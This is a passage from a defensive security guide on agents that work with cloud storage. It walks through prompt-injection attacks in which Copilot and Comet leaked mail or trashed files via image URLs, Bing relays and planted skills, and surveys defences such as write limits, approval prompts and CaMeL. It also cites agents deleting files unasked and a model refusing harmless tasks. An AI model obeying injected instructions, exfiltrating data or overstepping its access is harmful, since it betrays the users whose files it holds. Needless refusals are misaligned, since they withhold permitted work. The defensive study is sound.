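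A classifier meant to catch injections missed this one because the email read like instructions to a human employee and never mentioned an AI. Another filter removed links to outside websites but missed some less common ways of writing them. The browser would also load images only from approved domains, but Ravia's team found two Microsoft services on the approved list that would fetch an outside address on request. Only the SharePoint service required the user to accept an invitation first. Copilot could therefore write an image address that pointed to the Teams service, which would deliver the data to the attacker.

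According to Willison (2025), Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and the fix was in place by 11 June. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft acknowledged the flaw but said it had found no evidence of real attacks.

#### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), a report on research by the security company Varonis, describes an attack of the same name that required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions, so the attacker could tell it to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Two further weaknesses let the data out.

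Microsoft had a filter that turned images in Copilot's replies into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser had already loaded the image, while the reply was still appearing. The browser's list of approved domains again didn't help, because it included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search opened the attacker's address to examine the supposed picture.

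Taler's published example took only an email's subject line, which can still be valuable because some services put login codes there. He says the same method could reach files in OneDrive and SharePoint. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) stated that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers and that no attacks had been reported.

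#### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack that also needed one click. The link opened Copilot Personal and immediately ran a prompt in which the attacker told Copilot to search the user's connected accounts, then open a web address with the results attached. Copilot's tool for reading web pages sent the request straight to the attacker's server.

In one of Varonis' tests, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. The published tests focus on Gmail, but the same prompt could have searched a connected Google Drive or OneDrive account. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft took about eight months to fix it. Until then, users would have been safest disconnecting their accounts, but those who hadn't heard of the flaw had no reason to.

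#### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more ways to steal data through an unread email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as separate chains of flaws. Each began when Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering an ordinary question.

In one attack, Copilot put confidential data into an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker. In another, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained a link with data attached. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that Microsoft's background software followed the link between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, even if the user never opened the file. The second attack is a particular concern for cloud storage, because an agent that can only save files seems unable to send data to anyone.

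In the third, Copilot ran a program in its code sandbox that sent data directly to an outside server. Antipov notes that Microsoft had promised in its documentation that no network traffic would enter or leave such sandboxes. The same code interpreter is available to agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

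Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft fixed the sandbox first, then the saved files, and finally the Bing route. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. Cato knew of no customers affected by the flaws.

The lack of known victims is less reassuring here than it would be for ransomware, because customers have few signs to look for. Varonis says the request in CoSnitch looked like Copilot opening any other page. In SearchLeak and two of the three ReLeak chains, the final request came from Microsoft's servers, not the customer's network. Microsoft is therefore much better placed than its customers to find out whether anyone used these flaws.

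### What each remedy costs

#### Blocking remote images

If a chat window never loads images from outside addresses, an attacker can't use those images to carry data out. This rule would have closed the image routes in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. It would also have stopped the Copilot Cowork leak if Teams and Outlook had applied it to messages from the agent. The program has to block the images as the reply appears, because SearchLeak worked in the moments before Microsoft's filter acted.

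If the application blocks external images, users lose any pictures, charts and logos that it doesn't store itself. This is a small loss for an assistant that mainly summarises contracts. However, a company that buys its assistant usually depends on the vendor to offer the setting. Blocking images also doesn't stop files from leaving through clickable links, uploads or code.

#### Fixing the destinations

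A developer can hard-code the destination in the tool so that the model supplies only the content. An agent that saves meeting notes and sends them to the office manager needs only one folder and one recipient. This is safer than a domain allowlist because an injected instruction cannot redirect the file, even to another account on an allowed domain.

The agent becomes less flexible because someone has to change the tool whenever a new recipient is needed. The developer must also check what happens after delivery. In the Copilot Cowork attack, the message went to the user, as intended, and the data left when Teams loaded the images in the message. Plain-text messages without link previews would avoid this, but they would look worse and could not include formatted tables.

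When an agent needs a longer list of allowed domains, Taler recommends reviewing the list for any that fetch addresses supplied by users, because data could leave through them. Removing such a domain can disable useful features, such as image search or web page previews.

#### Checking whose account receives the data

Embrace The Red proposed that Claude's sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would have made the attacker's key useless in both the Files interface and Claude Cowork demonstrations, without blocking ordinary uploads.

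Checking which account a request uses takes more engineering than a domain allowlist. The credential is inside an encrypted request, so the checking software has to decrypt the request or add the right credential itself. It also has to handle each permitted service's way of identifying customers. The check would block some legitimate work, such as a freelancer's agent uploading a finished report to a client's account. Vendors are better placed than their customers to build this check, and a customer can reasonably ask for it before turning on network access.

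The check covers only direct uploads, so data still gets out if a request goes to the right account at a service that then opens the attacker's address.

#### Blocking downloads from sensitive sites

SharePoint administrators can block downloads for a whole site or for files with a particular sensitivity label. PromptArmor recommends this to stop an agent from obtaining pre-authenticated links.

People can open the affected files only in a browser. They can't download, print or sync them, or open them in other applications, including the desktop versions of Word and Excel. This restriction may suit a site that holds documents about payroll or a planned merger, but it would make daily work very difficult in a department that edits large spreadsheets.

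Blocking downloads protects the file but may not protect its text. If the agent can still read the document some other way, it can copy passages into an image address or a message. The administrator should therefore check whether the agent can still open files on a site where downloads are blocked.

#### Opening only addresses that the user supplied

A page-reading tool can refuse any address that the user did not type or paste. The match has to be exact, so that if a user supplies the address of a news article and an injection adds a password to the end, the tool refuses to open it.

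CoSnitch shows why the software also needs to identify which text the user typed. The attacker's prompt arrived in a link, and Copilot treated it as the user's request. Requiring an exact match would still have blocked the final address, because that address contained the stolen data, which the attacker couldn't have put in the link in advance. But an attacker could list several complete addresses in the link and learn something from which one the assistant opened. The software should therefore not treat text from a link as the user's until the user has read it and pressed send.

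With this rule, the assistant can't follow links from one page to the next or research a subject by itself. OpenAI's crawler-based rule for ChatGPT keeps more of these functions but leaves slightly more room for small leaks, because the attacker can choose among many public addresses.

A company can close these routes with less disruption by separating jobs. An assistant that summarises stored contracts can usually work without web requests, remote images or network access for code. Employees can do web research in a separate session with no storage connected.

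### How far a company can close every route

The ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. A storage assistant needs private files to be useful, and many companies have to read documents from outsiders. Malicious ones are hard to detect, as EchoLeak's ordinary-looking email showed. But an assistant rarely needs to contact an unknown server to summarise a contract, and a program can block that connection without interpreting any text.

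Copilot's history shows how hard it is to close every route in a large product. Faisal points out that each new ability, such as creating files or running code, gave the data another way to leave. Fixing one attack did not always close the route it used. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June 2026, but ReLeak used a similar route through Bing until 15 November and, unlike SearchLeak, did not need a click.

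Other researchers have found more routes in the same family of products. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could lead to an escape from Copilot's sandbox. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* described a flaw that let a malicious skill send data out of Copilot Cowork. Microsoft has mitigated that flaw.

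Cato concluded from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but attacks have repeatedly used Microsoft's own services as relays, which supports it. Finding new routes is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

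All of these flaws were in broad products that can read mail, write files, run code and call many other services. A company that builds a narrow agent has a much better chance of closing the routes by which files leave. If the agent has three tools, no code sandbox and a plain-text display, a reviewer can list those routes on one page and check them again after every change. Customers of a large office suite can't do this, because the vendor can add a helper service without telling them. They should still close the routes they know about and keep their most confidential files where the assistant can't read them.

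## Controlling uploads, sharing, overwriting and deletion

An agent that cannot send data out can still damage the storage it works in. With write access, it can create, move, share, overwrite and delete files, and storage plugins have quickly been adding tools for these actions. Colleagues usually see the agent's changes under the user's name, so if an attacker gets an office manager's agent to save a false invoice, it looks as if the manager saved it.

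### How far the damage spreads and how to undo it

The table runs roughly from the damage that is easiest to undo to the hardest.

| What the agent does | Who it affects | How easily someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves files to a recoverable bin | Everyone who uses the files | Easily, if someone notices before the service empties the bin |
| Overwrites a record | Everyone who relies on it | Easily, if the service kept the earlier version, though people may already have acted on the false one |
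| Plants a false document | Colleagues who open it | Deleting the file is easy, but recovering a payment may not be |
| Plants a poisoned file | Any later session that reads it, including colleagues' sessions | Deleting the file doesn't reverse what those sessions did |
| Plants malware | Anyone who opens it, and possibly others on their network | Someone has to clean each infected computer |
| Shares a file with outsiders, or moves it to a widely shared folder | The owner of the information | Withdrawing access doesn't retrieve copies |
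| Deletes files permanently | Everyone who uses the files | Only from a separate backup |

The best data on such damage comes from agents that work on a user's own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved harm or a demonstrated attack, 44 per cent concerned overwriting and similar changes, 39 per cent deletion and 17 per cent leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases were partly or wholly unrecoverable.

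These percentages don't carry over directly to cloud storage, which often has a bin and a version history. People are also more likely to report dramatic failures. But keeping files in a cloud doesn't make them safe. In one case, an agent destroyed irreplaceable personal documents in iCloud, Apple's storage service.

Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. Limits on write access therefore protect against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

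### The emailed request that emptied folders

In December 2025 the AI security company Straiker demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a user who has connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive and asks it to "check my email and complete all my recent organization tasks". An attacker has sent the user an email that looks like a friendly note from a colleague and lists housekeeping steps, including deleting loose files and files of certain types. Comet followed the list and moved real files to the Drive trash without asking for confirmation.

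Rousseau calls this attack a wiper, meaning malware that destroys data, and The Hacker News reported that it could wipe a user's entire Drive. In the published demonstration, however, the attack only moved files to the trash, where the user could still have restored them. The danger is greater in shared folders, where colleagues may not know why their files have gone. Neither account reports a fix for this attack. The Comet patch mentioned in The Hacker News was for HashJack, a different attack that hides prompts in web addresses.

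Rousseau stresses that the attack needed no jailbreak, meaning wording designed to make a model break its safety rules. It was still an indirect prompt injection, because Comet treated the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user. Straiker also describes it that way in its own caption. The Hacker News says the attack did not rely on prompt injection, and there is some basis for this, since the user had told Comet to carry out tasks it found in the inbox. But the user asked for help with their own tasks, and a stranger can't create one by sending an email.

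The user's manager could have sent the same email as a legitimate request, so a scanner that looks for suspicious wording has little to detect. A filter for phrases such as "clean up everything" would also flag emails from real colleagues. Rousseau's recommendation to require explicit confirmation for mass deletion is stronger because it works whatever the email says.

She also argues that the polite tone and numbered steps made Comet more likely to comply. This is plausible, but she published no comparison with blunter emails, and the politeness study she cites tested answers to multiple-choice questions.

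### Folders that an agent treats as instructions

In most folders, a planted file has an effect only if someone opens it or an agent's search finds it. But some agents load the contents of a particular folder as instructions. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork looks for custom skills in `/Documents/Cowork/skills/` in the user's OneDrive at the start of each conversation. According to Microsoft, a user can have up to 50 of these skills, each with up to 20 companion files, such as scripts. Cowork shows the name of each skill it loads but can run scripts without showing the individual steps.

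A program can install a skill by writing a file to this folder. An experimental feature of Microsoft's package tool APM does this, and Bullock's *Upload Cowork Skills to your OneDrive* (2026) provides a script that puts a skill into a chosen user's folder. These are legitimate tools for developers and administrators, but PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) warns that anyone with write access to a user's OneDrive, including through a compromised computer that syncs with it, can plant a skill that affects every later session. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* says the company does not validate custom skills.

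PromptArmor's earlier file-theft demonstration began with a skill that the user had uploaded, so it did not show an agent planting one. The following risks are inferred from how the folder works. If a poisoned contract steered any plugin with write access to the user's OneDrive, the plugin could save a new skill there. Cowork would find the skill in the next conversation, even if the user had deleted the contract. Cowork might also be able to plant the skill itself, because it already saves skills to this folder at a user's request. Microsoft designed Cowork to have the user confirm the draft in the chat first, and an administrator should test whether an injection can bypass that step.

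The same concern may apply to Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft's *Use skills with Copilot in Excel to complete repeatable tasks* explains that Copilot in Excel can load custom skills from OneDrive. Microsoft's *Use OneDrive stored user defined custom skills in PowerPoint Copilot (web)* (2026) announced a similar feature for PowerPoint from late July 2026 and said administrators did not need to take any action.

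A company should block plugins from writing to any such folder and alert someone when its contents change. PromptArmor recommends that an administrator review every custom skill before use. Reviews slow down employees who write their own skills, but a skill should be checked at least as carefully as a new plugin.

### Evidence that planted files spread

There is little evidence of agents planting files that affect other users, and most of it comes from research demonstrations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the closest to the cloud-storage case. In its setting, each user has a separate assistant with a private memory, and the compromise spreads between assistants only through material that their users create and share. The paper also describes earlier attacks that spread by themselves through email assistants, group messages and direct exchanges between models.

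*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines instructions that survive from one session to the next, which it says earlier work on self-spreading prompts had not shown. It found that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, which makes sense for a poisoned file because it is harmless until another agent reads it. *Weaponizing autonomy*, by the security company ThreatDown, describes malicious skills that rewrite an agent's memory file so that the attacker's instructions persist, but these skills affect agents on a user's own computer.

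None of these sources documents a real attack that spread through a company's Drive or OneDrive. Each step is plausible, however, so it is reasonable to take simple precautions, such as keeping agent-written files out of later searches, without assuming that such an attack is likely.

### Seven limits on writing

The plugin or other software outside the model should enforce these limits, in roughly this order.

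The first is to make access read-only by default. An assistant that answers questions about contracts doesn't need to change them, and without write access it can't cause any of the damage in the table. The user then has to save the answer by hand, which is little trouble twice a week but a lot of work fifty times a day.

If the agent has to save files, it should create them only in a separate output folder. The plugin should set the folder, because the model could choose the wrong one. Other people should not have automatic access to the folder, and agents should not search it until someone has checked the new files. Cowork saves its output in a OneDrive folder called Cowork, and its skills path also includes a folder of that name. A rule that allows writing anywhere under Cowork could therefore let an agent install skills.

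The next limit is to save new versions of files instead of overwriting them. The agent must not be able to delete the old versions, or the history offers little protection. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, which programmers use to track changes, has this weakness because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can erase. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. A storage plugin could do something similar by saving every edit as a draft.

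The plugin should share files only with named people inside the organisation, and it should reject open links. Limiting recipients to the company's domain isn't enough, since a payroll file shared with every employee is still a serious leak. The same rule has to cover moving files, because Cowork can move sensitive files into places where more people can open them, according to PromptArmor. It should also cover tools that let outsiders add files, such as the `create_file_request` tool discussed in PromptArmor's *Dropbox Connector Risk*. Under these limits, employees will have to share files with clients themselves.

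The storage service or plugin should scan each upload for malware before anyone else can open it. An agent that writes summaries doesn't need to upload programs, scripts or documents that contain macros (small programs inside a document), so the plugin can reject those file types. A malware scanner won't detect a false account number or a prompt injection written in ordinary prose.

Deletion should only move files to a bin, and the agent should have no tool that empties it. The administrator should check how long the service keeps deleted files and whether the user or only an administrator can restore them. Removing the delete tool is safer still, and Microsoft says Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint. But an agent without a delete tool can still destroy a document by replacing its contents with nothing. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents doing this on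 local disks.

The last limit is on how many files the agent can change in a given period. With a limit of 20 files per session, a misguided clean-up would stop after 20 files instead of 2,000. The plugin should count files affected, not calls, because one call can delete a folder that contains thousands of files. This limit does not prevent a single damaging change, such as replacing the bank account number on an invoice.

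### A request to save a summary

Suppose the office manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract and save the summary. The contract contains injected instructions to do several other things. The plugin enforces the limits above.

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the contract and read it | Passes | The agent may read this folder |
| Create a summary in the output folder | Passes | It is a new document in the permitted place, and the malware scan finds nothing |
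| Save a second summary under the same name | Passes as a new version | The first summary remains available |
| Change the supplier's account number in the payments spreadsheet | Blocked | The file is outside the output folder |
| Create a link that anyone can open | Blocked | The plugin doesn't allow open links |
| Move the contract to a folder for all staff | Blocked | The move would change who can read it |
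| Save a file in the Cowork skills folder | Blocked | Agents may load its contents as instructions |
| Share the summary with a named colleague | Waits for approval | The recipient is internal, but the manager didn't ask for this |
| Delete last month's summary | Waits for approval | If the manager agrees, the file goes to the bin |

These limits don't stop the agent from saving a summary with the wrong account number. The summary should link to the contract, and anyone making a payment should check the account number against a record the agent can't edit.

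### What an approval prompt has to show

Two calls in the example wait for a person, who can judge them only if the prompt shows the exact file, its destination folder, who can open that folder, and the full address of every recipient. The prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software workers handle permission requests. The manager learns very little from a request to "organise files", but has a reason to refuse a request to move 214 files to the bin from Contracts, a folder that 18 colleagues use.

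Even a precise description of the next action can be misleading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending the report would break the user's instruction.

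Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about email, cloud documents and purchasing. Half the requests were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
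| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it better is less certain, because the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They might do worse at work, where harmful requests are rare and unexpected.

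Cowork's approval prompts show a full preview of some actions, such as emails, and a summary of others. The user can click "Show parameters" to see the technical details. For a file operation, the prompt should show the folder and who can access it without that click. The plugin should also require approval again if the agent changes the file, destination or recipients after the user approves them.

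### Why people approve without reading

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

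Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People might be more careful with their own files. But other studies also find that many users don't read prompts:

- Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.
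- *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

People without a software background did much better than Anthropic's testers in a short simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved each action individually blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. The prompts were few and in plain language, which may explain the difference. Even so, 12 of 34 allowed the agent to permanently delete an old timesheet unasked.

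Yan also had one group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that reviewed each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. An organisation that wants firm limits on deletion or outside sharing should therefore set them centrally.

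Convenience features can remove the protection that approval prompts still provide. Cowork offers "Approve All" for several pending requests and "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation. PromptArmor recommends that companies forbid employees from using "Don't ask again" for actions such as sending messages or changing files. This ban is sensible for high-risk actions, but extending it to every saved summary would produce more of the prompts that people ignore.

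### Approving low-risk actions automatically

An agent might make 60 calls a day, of which 54 read files, 4 save new summaries and 2 share or delete something. If the first two groups are approved automatically, the employee sees only 2 approval prompts and is much more likely to read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent, but warns that this works only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

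Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division. Claude Code automatically allows reads, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. A second model checks riskier actions. By default it blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, and it does not treat a vague request to "clean up" as permission to delete a batch of items, the kind of rule that might have stopped Comet.

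In Anthropic's test with paid testers, this automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It missed 17 per cent of a separate set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

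All these results come from coding, so a storage vendor would need to run its own tests. A storage plugin has far fewer possible actions than a coding agent, and fixed rules can cover many of them. Reading a permitted folder and creating a document in the output folder can run without approval if the outbound routes are closed. Sharing, moving, overwriting and deleting should require approval unless the plugin blocks them. Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* describes a similar threshold in a consumer product, which asks before it deletes files or modifies cloud storage.

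### Scheduled tasks

A scheduled task may run when the user isn't there to approve its actions. Microsoft says Copilot Tasks may ask for the necessary approvals during setup so that the task can run unattended later. The user therefore gives permission before the agent has read the files for that run. For example, someone who approves a Friday clean-up in March can't know that a supplier will send a poisoned file in June.

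Cowork lets users run a new scheduled task immediately so that they can watch it and approve its actions. Watching the first run may reveal a badly written request, but not an injection that arrives later. PromptArmor adds that an injection can take effect each time the task runs.

The safest arrangement is to let scheduled tasks read files and create new ones in the output folder, and hold every other action until the user returns. Claude Code is stricter with unattended runs and ends them if its checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, because there is nobody to ask. Rate limits should also carry over between runs, since an hourly task allowed to change 20 files per run could change 480 in a day.

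## Keeping untrusted text from deciding what the tools do

An agent with narrow access, few ways to send data out and strict limits on writing still has to choose which permitted tool to call, on which file and for which recipient. If it makes that choice after reading a contract that contains malicious instructions, whoever wrote them can influence the choice.

Several research groups have designed agents in which text from a file may supply the content of an action but may not choose the action, the destination or the recipient. For example, an agent can summarize a supplier's contract, but the contract's text can't cause it to send an email or determine who receives one. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger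 an action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so it holds even when an injection misleads the model.

### Training the model to resist injections

Developers also train models to prioritise the user's instructions over text in documents and web pages. Training doesn't restrict what the agent can do, and the company using the model doesn't have to build anything. It can also work well against known attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted every injection without any other defence. They warn that this may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark, because attackers who could adapt had some success against every leading model tested in a large competition.

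Attackers who study a particular defence do much better. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Nasr and colleagues got past a combination of two training methods every time, and past 12 other defences with similar ease. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop small alterations to a picture from fooling a classifier.

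A well-trained model attempts fewer harmful tool calls, but training can't guarantee that an attacker will never cause a particular one, such as sending the payroll file to a stranger.

### Patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents. In the simplest, the action selector, the model translates the user's request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. An injection in a file therefore can't reach the model, but the assistant also can't summarise the file.

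In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the office manager wants a summary of a supplier's contract, the plan is to search, read, summarise and save. A hidden instruction in the contract to email the payroll file fails because the plan has no email step. The injection can still change the summary or misuse a call in the plan. For example, if the plan is only to find and move files, an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The plan should therefore specify which folders the assistant may use, as well as which tools.

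Map-reduce keeps files from affecting one another. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Another model then sends the files marked as invoices. A poisoned file can get itself marked as an invoice, but the attacker could do the same with a fake invoice. The poisoned file can't make the agent open or send anything else, provided that the second model receives only the answers and not the text of the files.

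The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. It uses a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$SUMMARY`. The privileged model uses that name in a tool call without seeing the output, and the software inserts the output when it runs the call.

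This pattern alone doesn't stop a file's contents from determining who receives a message. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, the quarantined model finds an email address in an untrusted text and the privileged model sends a message to it. A poisoned file could supply the attacker's address. To prevent this, the system must record where each value came from.

In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program, which allows more complicated tasks. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deletes the user's original wording once the agent has turned it into a query. This helps when a user unknowingly pastes an injection into the request.

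### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a written program with a record of each value's origin. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. For the manager's summary, it might write something like this:

```
matches  = search_files("supplier contract")
contract = read_file(matches[0])
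summary  = reading_model("Summarise this contract", contract)
create_file(folder="Summaries", name="Contract summary", content=summary)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs these lines and makes the calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the reading model has no tools and that the interpreter stores that model's output in tagged variables. The tags let the interpreter track which sources contributed to a value and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that permits or refuses the call. For example, a policy might refuse any email containing private data that the recipient isn't allowed to read.

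The planning model never sees the contract or the summary, so an injection in either can't add a line to the program. An outsider could still share a file called "supplier contract" and have the agent summarise that one instead. The agent would then save one misleading summary in the expected folder.

CaMeL makes agents less capable because the planning model has to write the program before it sees any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss of capability with recent models in teams of agents, where a coordinating agent delegates work to others. They used 112 tasks about industrial equipment (AssetOpsBench) and 97 tasks involving email, files, banking, chat and travel (MultiAgentDojo).

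| Test and model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The last row covers only 45 tasks, because Fable 5 refused the other 52 even though they were harmless. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. Older models' scores fell much more. GPT-4.1's, for instance, fell from 78.4 to 38.1 per cent on MultiAgentDojo with CaMeL on each agent. The researchers set no data policies, so the figures reflect the effect of planning in advance but not of refused calls.

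Multi-CaMeL fixes a weakness that appears when agents work together. In one demonstration, each agent was running CaMeL correctly, but a database of job applicants contained an injection. The coordinating agent put text from the database into its written request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent sent a summary to the right colleague and also emailed it to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL passes such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. A company with one agent for Drive and another for email needs a similar separation between them.

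*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that the restricted Python used for CaMeL's plans still has features that make a plan hard to analyse before it runs.

### FIDES and its successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planning model choose one tool call at a time. FIDES attaches two labels to everything the agent handles. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several sources takes the most restrictive combination of their labels.

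When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model process it. It can also open the variable and read the text itself, but its context then becomes untrusted, and policy checks block later calls that require a trusted context. When the researchers turned off these checks, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a poisoned text and then making such calls.

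FIDES can also restrict the isolated model to a limited set of answers, such as yes or no when it checks whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short to carry an injected instruction, so a policy can allow it to guide the next step.

With GPT-4o, an older model, an undefended agent completed 75 per cent of the office tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, while FIDES completed 59 per cent with its checks on. An agent with similar checks but no hidden variables completed 37 per cent, because once it had read any untrusted text, the checks blocked many of its later actions.

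Kolluri and colleagues improved on this in February 2026 with Prudentia, which gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions that would be refused. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent of tasks with about 19 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7 per cent with about 37. The researchers assumed that people would stop every harmful call they were asked about, which is optimistic given how often people approve such requests without reading them.

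FlowSh, a more recent system, covers agents that run programs (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026, *FLOWSH*). It tracks which files a program actually reads and holds back the program's changes until it has checked them. On 17 office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that requested approval for everything it could not guarantee, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks.

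FlowSh also stores labels with the files it saves. If an agent saves a summary of an untrusted contract, later sessions will still treat the summary as untrusted. This helps against planted files, which otherwise look like the user's own work. FlowSh keeps its labels in a computer's file system, so a cloud-storage plugin would need its own way to record them.

### Who may read the result

To keep data confidential, these systems let it go to a destination only if everyone who can read that destination is also allowed to read every source that contributed to the data.

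In symbols, let R(x) be the set of people who may read a source x. If the agent produces a text d from the sources x₁ to xₙ, then

R(d) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

where ∩ means the people who are in both sets. If D is the set of people who can read the destination, the agent may send d there only if

D ⊆ R(d)

which means that everyone in D is also in R(d). Costa and colleagues write this condition as S ⊑ R, where S is the data's permitted readers and R is the destination's readers. Their symbol orders labels from less to more restrictive, so the condition has the same meaning.

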